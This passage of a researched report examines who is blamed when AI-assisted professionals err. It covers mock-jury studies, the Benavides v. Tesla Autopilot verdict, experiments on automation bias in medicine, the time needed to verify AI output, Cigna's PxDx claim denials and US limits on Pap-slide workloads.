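None of these experiments had participants choose between the doctor and the vendor. According to Bettelheim, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and colleagues write in a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopt the technology. Their explanation, which resembles Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, is that people think the human operator controls how the technology is used, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

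Patil and colleagues' article is a short policy brief, not a new experiment. According to Healthcare in Europe's summary, *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?*, they predict that liability will depend on whom society considers at fault, and that society will expect doctors to know when to trust a program and when to override it. They think this unrealistic expectation could cause burnout and more errors. They want hospitals to help doctors learn when to rely on AI, so that each doctor doesn't have to work it out alone.

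In a 2021 US survey, 66 per cent of the public thought physicians should be responsible for an error in care involving AI, while 33 per cent named vendors and 23 per cent named health care organisations. Among physicians, the figures were 57, 44 and 29 per cent. Some respondents evidently named more than one party. Physicians were more likely than the public to hold vendors and organisations responsible, but they still named physicians most often.

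Findings on who should be held responsible are mixed. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review from December 2025, found little data on legal questions and no clear consensus about responsibility. Respondents to an international survey thought the physicians using AI should bear primary responsibility, but a study in Oman found support for sharing liability between physicians and manufacturers. A general question about responsibility is also easier to answer than a question about a real case. Someone who names the doctor in a survey might change their mind on learning that the vendor had concealed a known fault.

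### Shared control of a car

Experiments on self-driving cars compare the human and the machine more directly. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies in which US participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. In the versions with shared control, either the human or the machine operated the car while the other monitored it and could intervene. Participants rated how much each was to blame and how far each had caused the death, on a scale up to 100. For the machine, some rated the car itself and others the company that designed it.

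When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more. The second case resembles a radiologist approving a wrong AI draft, because the machine stays on course towards the pedestrian and the human monitor fails to correct it.

Awad and colleagues also compared this car with a fully automated one that made the same mistake. The machine's average rating was 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when a human was monitoring it, so the presence of a human who failed to intervene reduced the machine's share of the blame. This is probably the best experimental evidence that putting a human in the loop protects the company behind the machine.

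However, the difference between human and machine was much smaller under more realistic conditions. When both had made mistakes, the human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in each of the first two studies. The difference was 10.7 points in the fourth study, which presented the crash as a newspaper article, and 2.6 points in the fifth, which did the same with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. Awad and colleagues emphasise that the effect appeared again and that 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the human more. That makes the direction of the effect fairly convincing, but a difference of 2.6 points out of 100 would hardly affect a lawyer's decision about whom to sue.

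They predicted that juries would be "biased to absolve the car manufacturer" when both driver and car had made mistakes. They worried that manufacturers would then have too little reason to improve their cars, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed.

### What a real jury did

*Benavides v. Tesla* tested that prediction. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

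In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million (Reuters, 2025), making Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial.

The jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla, which fits the experiments. It still found Tesla partly at fault, even though McGee was obviously careless and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. Soon after the verdict, Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) observed that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver might not work with juries, but that the award might not survive an appeal.

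The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it did not restrict the use of Autopilot in the area where the crash happened, had no camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and did not brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. In faulting the lack of a camera, they treated the driver's inattention as a risk that Tesla should have designed for. A patient could make a similar argument against a vendor whose program depends on a radiologist's careful review but lets the radiologist approve reports without opening the images. The patient would first have to persuade a court to treat the program as a product.

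In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and several other business groups argue in support of Tesla that McGee was steering and pressing the accelerator himself, and so overriding the car's safety features. They argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that holding Tesla liable for leaving out additional technology will discourage manufacturers from offering driver assistance at all. They also point out that drivers knew they had to stay attentive while using such systems, but the plaintiffs' theory assumes that knowing this isn't enough to keep people attentive.

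Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

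Even if the verdict stands, it is only one case, and McGee was a driver, not a licensed professional who owed a patient skilled care. Jurors might expect more of a radiologist whose job is to check the program, but they might also have more sympathy for a radiologist with a heavy workload than for a driver looking for his phone.

### From mock juries to real claims

Participants in these experiments read a short description and gave individual opinions. Real jurors see documents, hear experts from both sides and have to agree on a verdict. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that competing experts might change the results. A vendor's internal records might change them even more, since no vignette in these medical studies gave participants evidence that a company had ignored a known fault.

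The experiments also begin after the patient has been harmed, but a doctor deciding whether to follow a program's advice needs to know how likely harm is. If the doctor is confident the advice is dangerous, rejecting it may be both better for the patient and legally safer, because preventing the injury is the best way to avoid a malpractice verdict.

Nearly all of this research concerns doctors and drivers, so it offers little evidence about lawyers or therapists. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, published in November 2026, used a legal decision instead. Participants read one of three versions of a case in which someone had given too little weight to mitigating information. But the researchers changed the AI's function, the human's authority and the opportunities to intervene all at once, so the study can't show which of these affected blame. That matters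 because the liability sink argument depends on whether people blame a reviewer less when the reviewer had less power.

Real verdicts can't yet fill these gaps, because there are few precedents on AI and malpractice, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury decides them. Manufacturers also avoid jury trials by settling. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash in which a car on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck.

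Mock juries can still be informative about settlements, because lawyers negotiate according to what they think a jury would do. A radiologist's insurer that expects three-quarters of jurors to side with the patient will probably offer more than one that expects half. But a mock verdict against the radiologist doesn't show whether the vendor would contribute to the settlement. Malpractice insurers' claims records would be better evidence, if they include whether an AI tool was involved and how much each party paid.

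## How well do professionals catch AI errors when they review?

The liability sink argument assumes that a professional who reviews an AI's output can't reliably catch its errors. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice and by recording what doctors did when a program got a case wrong. A program that is usually right tends to make doctors more accurate overall, but when the program was wrong, doctors in the main experiments caught between about a fifth and a little under half of its errors. Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine, so it applies to lawyers and therapists only by analogy.

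### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explained the bias as a problem of how people allocate attention. On that view, people whose assistant is usually right tend to turn their attention elsewhere, even if they are not lazy.

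*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the classic medical experiment, from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. These figures don't carry over directly to practice, because a real product with a 30 per cent error rate would probably lose its users' trust quickly.

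Later trials used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the rest.

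The averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation misled participants, because three of the six cases contained no planted error and, NEJM Clinician reports, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. GPT-4o's age matters little here because the researchers chose the errors.

Another 2025 experiment, by Biro and colleagues, more closely resembled an actual sign-off. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one dealt with all four. Ninety per cent of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy. Epocrates reports that they sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited.

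It is unclear how far experience protects a reviewer. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called the wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did much worse. The experienced aneurysm readers may have done better because a false alarm directs an expert to a particular spot, which the expert can examine and dismiss.

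### Seeing the AI's answer first

Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. This finding gives a medical reason for the double reading that mock jurors rewarded, in which the radiologist reads the scan once before seeing the program's result.

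Professionals who record their own answer before seeing the AI's can still be misled by it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions. For each question, they recorded an answer, saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

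Doctors kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and the program was wrong. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the program's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Citations are supposed to make an answer easier to check, but here they seem to have made some wrong answers more convincing. The numbers are small, though, and a doctor who was already half persuaded may have read the sources more generously.

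In another 44 decisions, the doctor and the program were both wrong at first, and the doctors corrected none of them. Altogether, the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the program was wrong, or 34 per cent.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong AI advice led them to overturn a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right, so this isn't the share of AI errors that the experts failed to catch. Good advice led them to correct a wrong judgment only 29 times. The 7 per cent figure was about the same with and without time pressure, so giving reviewers more time may not be enough to prevent these mistakes.

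### Looking for rare errors

People find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely appears. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written clinical summaries contained invented material in 1.47 per cent of cases and omissions in 3.45 per cent. A doctor reviewing such summaries would read about 67 without invented material for each one that had some. Reviewers can easily miss errors this rare, but the errors add up when a hospital produces thousands of summaries.

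A reviewer may also rationally decide that checking isn't worth the effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works this out for a financial brief containing nine figures. Checking a figure takes 3 minutes, so checking them all takes 27. A missed error wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking them all therefore saves time on average only if the chance that the brief contains an error is above 27/600, or 4.5 per cent. If a better program lowers that chance to 4 per cent, a reviewer who follows this rule stops checking every figure.

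The paper tested its predictions on an AI reviewer, not on people. The AI checked more as the stated error rate rose, though not exactly as the theory predicted. In medicine the threshold should be far lower, because a missed tumour does much more harm than the loss of ten hours. If a missed error did as much harm as losing 1,000 hours, the same 27-minute check would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.045 per cent. But the patient bears most of that harm and the reviewer spends the 27 minutes, so the reviewer may stop checking too soon.

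### Answers that are hard to check

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer more to an AI's output the harder it is to confirm independently. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

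Having the program explain its answers has not reliably protected clinicians from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't eliminate the harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a biased answer often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the model's chain of reasoning didn't help them, though that estimate is very imprecise. An explanation comes from the same program as the answer, so it can be just as wrong and make the answer more persuasive.

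Omissions are even harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission in legal drafts, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent the program missed. Lawyers can look up an invented case in a database, but nothing in the draft points to a missing precedent, so they can find it only by redoing the research the program was meant to spare them.

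Software often misses omissions too. The best method in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) caught a little over a third of the AI clinical notes that had omissions, at a usable rate of false alarms. The methods that helped had to redo part of the note-taker's work, first listing the facts from the consultation transcript and then looking for each one in the note.

Reviewers do much better when errors are frequent and they know what the output ought to contain. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Doctors correcting a transcript of their own words can often tell at once that a word is wrong, whereas a radiologist can catch a tumour the AI missed only by finding it in the image.

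### Losing the skill to disagree

Someone who relies on AI for long enough may lose the skill needed to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using a polyp-detection program in late 2021. After that, the program was active only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

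Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A fall of six percentage points in three months is surprisingly large for such experienced doctors. Because the study was observational, something other than the program may have caused the fall. The two groups of patients also differed, although the later group included more men, which should have raised detection.

The total number of examinations at the centres, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this increase could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience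 lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends examining the bowel while taking the instrument out and can strongly affect detection. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also did not change significantly. With the program on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, still below the rate before the centres had it. This could mean that doctors lost skill and the program only partly made up for it, but busier clinics and different patients would explain the result equally well.

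So the study is weak evidence that AI makes doctors worse, though it is a good reason to run a randomised trial. It also didn't test whether doctors caught the program's mistakes, but it is relevant because a doctor can find a polyp the program has missed only by searching as carefully as if there were no program.

### Why breast screening went better

The strongest evidence for combining AI with human readers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.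 That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that breast screening detects, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening also found 29 per cent more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

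The radiologists in MASAI were reading images with a program's help, whereas Biro's doctors were approving draft text that already looked finished. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, the program marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms with high scores, and one read the rest.

Sorting mammograms by risk may also help with vigilance, because it concentrates the cancers in a subset of the scans. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting could subconsciously change how readily a radiologist calls something abnormal. In MASAI, at least, any such change didn't increase false alarms overall.

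MASAI is consistent with the experiments with wrong advice, because it compared AI and radiologists together with radiologists alone. It didn't measure how often radiologists caught the program's errors or how well the program would have done alone. Human reviewers look worse in trials of diagnosis that did test the AI alone. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with a language model scored 76 per cent and doctors without one scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

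Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, designed the collaboration with AI more carefully and tested it with 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but clinicians and AI together still didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

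### The errors that remain after review

If a program produces 1,000 outputs and 2 per cent of them are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the 20 errors corrects 12 and signs the other 8 uncorrected. In general, the number of errors left after review is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of outputs, *e* the program's error rate and *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches. At these rates, a radiologist who signed 10,000 reports a year would sign 80 wrong ones.

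Sixty per cent is a generous assumption, judging by the experiments that allow a comparison:

| Task | Reviewers | AI outputs that were wrong | Reviewers right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | 27 radiologists | 30% | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Approving replies to patients | 20 primary care doctors | 22% | 33% |
| Answering dermatology questions | 46 doctors | 12.5% | 34% |
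| Diagnosing lung samples | 8 pathologists | 2.3% | 22% |

The last row comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This study is the closest match to the worked example because the program made the errors itself, and they were about as rare. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. The program was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings made with its help. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120 readings and matched the program's error in 93. At that rate of detection, about 16 of the 20 errors in the example would survive review.

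Automation bias explains few of those 93. Without the program, the pathologist had also got the case wrong in 81 of them and had been right in only 12. The program mostly failed on cases that the pathologists also found hard, which could help them defend a negligence claim.

Reviewers can also add errors. If the reviewer in the example wrongly changes 1 per cent of the 980 correct outputs, that adds about ten errors. Eighteen signed outputs are then wrong, only slightly fewer than the 20 without review. In the pathology trial, the pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2 per cent without the program to 91.7 per cent with it, but the program alone was right 97.7 per cent of the time. Judging by the trial's figures, the pathologists were still wrong in roughly 340 readings where the program was right, about 13 times the number of program errors they avoided.

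This doesn't mean that hospitals should remove the pathologists. On a different task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the same program wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. A pathologist who had learned to defer to it on the first set of tasks could do a lot of harm by deferring on this one.

Suppose the vendor improves the program in the example so that only 0.5 per cent of its outputs are wrong, or 5 in 1,000. Even if the reviewer now catches just 30 per cent of these errors, 3 or 4 remain instead of 8. Patients are better off, but the chance that an error gets through review has risen from 40 to 70 per cent.

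The catch rate is likely to fall like this because the first errors to disappear are probably the obvious ones, leaving errors in cases that doctors also find hard. The reviewer also encounters an error once in 200 outputs instead of once in 50, and so has better grounds for trusting the program each time.

The number of missed errors can even rise if the reviewer largely stops checking. A program with a 1 per cent error rate makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs. If the reviewer catches fewer than 20 per cent of them, more than 8 remain, a worse result than the old program with a careful reviewer.

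## Is there enough time to check?

Hospitals, insurers and law firms buy AI largely to save time, but checking its output takes time. If the check takes as long as the original work, no time is saved, and a check of a few seconds is unlikely to catch much. The professional who signs off on the output is responsible for the check, but an employer often decides how long it can take.

### When checking cancels the saving

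Suppose a professional needs time *T* to do a task without AI. With AI, running the tool and tidying its output takes *A*, and checking that output takes *V*. AI saves time only if *V* is less than *T* − *A*.

A radiologist might need ten minutes per scan, six to read the images and four to dictate the report. If a program drafts the report, and opening and editing the draft takes one minute, the program saves time only when the check takes less than nine minutes. The radiologist still has to search the images for tumours the program missed, so a proper check would take about six minutes. The total would fall to seven minutes, and the radiologist could finish 68 scans in an eight-hour day instead of 48.

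That is a useful gain, but the hospital may have hoped for more. If it sets a quota of *Q* reports per 480-minute day, the time left to check each report is *V* = 480/*Q* − *A*.

| Reports per day | Minutes per report | Minutes left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 7 | 6 |
| 96 | 5 | 4 |
| 120 | 4 | 3 |
| 160 | 3 | 2 |
| 240 | 2 | 1 |

At 160 reports a day, the radiologist has a third of the time a proper check takes. The hospital's figures would show that AI had more than tripled the radiologist's output. But four of the seven minutes saved on each report would come from not looking properly at the scan.

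The rule is only about time, so it doesn't settle whether AI is worth using. A hospital might reasonably use a program that saved no time if it made radiologists more accurate. Some public defenders seem to see AI in a similar way. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), several said they would use AI for a first pass through recorded evidence but would still watch the recordings themselves. Checking then takes about as long as the original task, and the benefit is mostly a second chance to notice something. Another interviewee expected people who were short of time to accept AI output without checking it, and wanted regulation to make a human check compulsory, but that requirement would not give those people any more time.

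### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers often gain almost nothing from AI once they have checked its work. The more efficient AI makes them, the more they need to verify its output by hand. In the break-even rule, *V* grows until it uses up most of *T* − *A*.

Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer at the University of Auckland, bases the paradox on two features of AI and one duty of lawyers. AI models don't understand whether their output is true, and users can't see how a model reached its answer. Lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he cites a study in which even tools made for law firms produced false information between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. He calls the paradox a hypothesis and doesn't say that lawyers should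 never use AI.

Newer tools may well make fewer errors, but that doesn't automatically shorten the check. Looking up every citation in a brief takes roughly as long whether one in five is wrong or one in five hundred. A more accurate tool saves checking time only if lawyers check less, whether or not they are allowed to.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in a Canadian online legal magazine, objects that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports. This is a good point. If a partner would have spent an hour checking a junior's draft anyway, only the checking beyond that hour should count against AI. The critique also argues that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from scratch, that lawyers shouldn't use general-purpose chatbots for legal research, and that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data.

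A reader replied in the comments that lawyers do use general-purpose chatbots, whether or not they should. The reader added that an invented case can take a long time to check because the lawyer is searching for something that doesn't exist, which isn't a problem with citations from a textbook. But neither side in this disagreement has measured how long checking takes.

The paradox is most plausible when checking means redoing the work, such as when a lawyer has to repeat the research to find out what a program left out. It is much less plausible for a routine letter whose facts the lawyer already knows. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) makes a similar distinction between low-stakes tasks, which take little effort to verify, and core legal work, which takes a lot.

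Software can speed up some checks. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) suggests that tools could reduce review time by separating easy citations from difficult ones. But a tool that only confirms that a case exists won't detect when a real case doesn't support the lawyer's point. Somebody still has to read the case to check that.

*From Process to Evidence* lists a lawyer's options when checking takes a lot of effort. The lawyer can decline the task, do it without AI, or use AI only for the parts that are easy to check. The lawyer can also check everything, even if that means redoing the work. The last option is to check what is practical, accept the remaining risk and certify the result. This probably saves the most time, but it can leave the lawyer liable for whatever the partial check missed.

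If thorough checking remains expensive, clients may see little of the promised saving. According to Lawfare, a report co-written by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton lists the need for human oversight as one of three bottlenecks that keep AI from reducing legal costs. The other two are the rules on who may practise law and the tendency of opposing sides in litigation to match each other's efforts.

### How fast radiologists already work

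Radiologists were short of time before AI began drafting their reports. In 2015, Robert McDonald and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic compared the number of CT and MRI images produced there with the staff available to read them. In 1999, a radiologist had to read an average of 2.9 images per minute. By 2010, the average was 16.1, or one image every three to four seconds throughout an eight-hour day.

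The figure of four seconds per image is an average calculated from workload, and no one timed the radiologists directly. A modern scan can consist of hundreds of thin slices, which a radiologist scrolls through quickly because neighbouring slices look much alike. So four seconds per image isn't necessarily careless, but it leaves little time for an extra task such as comparing the scan with a program's draft.

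Reading scans faster seems to cause errors. In a 2015 pilot study by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans at their normal speed and 12 at about twice that speed. They missed a major finding in 6 of the 60 normal readings and 16 of the 60 fast ones. The difference was large, but it comes from a very small study.

That doesn't contradict *Stuck on Suggestions*, in which time pressure made little difference to how often experts abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice. The two studies measured different failures. More time helps a radiologist who is searching for something, but it may do little for an expert who has already accepted the AI's advice.

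AI can also save time without rushing anyone. In the Swedish breast screening trial, most of the saving came from having one radiologist instead of two read the low-risk scans, so each remaining reading could take as long as before. A hospital can use the saved time to let its radiologists read more slowly or to give them more scans.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compared the test or treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged claims where the two didn't match Cigna's list. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took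 ten seconds to do 50.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take doctors a total of 100 hours. At four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours, about what 60 doctors work in two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors. The system avoided that expense only because doctors spent so little time on each denial.

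One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. He appealed, lost, and then asked for an independent review. Seven months after the test, the outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals could correct only a small share of any mistakes.

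Cigna replied that the reporting was full of errors. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and that its denials make up less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. According to Cigna, the check happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. Cigna also says that the software only matches codes and uses no algorithms or AI. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* also reports Cigna's statement that a physician reviews mismatched claims individually, no more than 50 at a time.

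If the list is sound, a quick denial may usually be correct, but that would be a reason to let the software decide alone, and it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature adds. Patients who sued Cigna in California said its insurance policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary.

Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used the system. A federal judge rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The judge held that Cigna couldn't read its policies as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a physician or another competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge wrote that, on the patients' account, doctors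 who spent 1.2 seconds per request couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors took. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the allegations about review time and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The judge had already dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits, and had dismissed three patients' remaining claims because they had nothing to rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not been used on them.

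The other patients' claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition went ahead. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the case should be a class action, and the court's existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

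The patients sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed the denials, so these doctors did not become liability sinks by signing. But they weren't treating the patients, and Cigna had made promises to the patients in its own name. A radiologist who signs too quickly is much easier to sue.

### The limit of 100 Pap slides a day

US law has limited the volume of Pap test reviews for more than thirty years. A laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches each slide of cervical cells for signs of cancer or changes that could lead to it. The work is much like reviewing the output of a fairly accurate AI, because it is repetitive and most slides are normal.

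Birdsong (2012), in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*, traces the limit of 100 slides per person in 24 hours to a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* article about women harmed by Pap tests that wrongly came back negative. Workers in some of the laboratories involved read about 200 slides a day or more. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards in 1988, and the resulting regulations set the limit.

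The current text in the eCFR closes several loopholes. Workers must take at least eight hours to read 100 slides, and someone who reads for four hours may examine only 50. Slides read at a second laboratory count towards the same total. The laboratory must record the slides and the hours. A supervisor must also set a limit for each worker, based partly on rechecking 10 per cent of the cases the worker called negative. The supervisor must reconsider that limit at least every six months. The 100 slides are an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use the number as a performance target.

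Laboratories later began using machines that select the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation by an FDA official, explains how to count these slides. Reading 100 slides in 480 minutes allows 4.8 minutes each, so:

- a slide that the worker reads in full counts as one, or 4.8 minutes;
- a slide on which the worker looks only at the machine's selection and finds nothing abnormal counts as half, or 2.4 minutes;
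- a slide on which the worker looks at the selection and then reads the whole slide counts as one and a half, or 7.2 minutes.

A worker could therefore review up to 200 machine-screened slides a day if none needed a full reading. If one in five did, the average slide would count as 0.7 and the maximum would be 142. This way of counting gives workers credit for looking more closely, whereas a quota that counted every slide as one would reward them for passing doubtful slides without a full reading.

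These limits have a weaker basis than their precision suggests. Gutierrez notes that the limit of 100 came from expert opinion. The manufacturers' studies behind the limits for machine-screened slides recorded how many slides each worker read in a day, but not how long each slide took. The FDA issued its counting method in 2010 because laboratories counted differently. A later government study of 102 cytotechnologists found that the median time for a full reading fitted the limit of 100 reasonably well, though basing the limit on slower readings might require changing it.

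Some specialists think the limit is too high. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, told a federal advisory committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers wouldn't be enough. CAP Today reports a recommendation that a laboratory's average not exceed 70 slides a day under the FDA's way of counting. Workers who reach the legal maximum every day have no extra time for difficult slides, but an average of 70 would leave some.

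Gutierrez also described a proposal to have the machine calculate each worker's limit from their recent reading times. That could protect slower workers from a limit designed for faster ones, but it might give more slides to people who were fast because they were careless. The proposal would have kept each limit within a range drawn from the government study, which would reduce that risk but not remove it.

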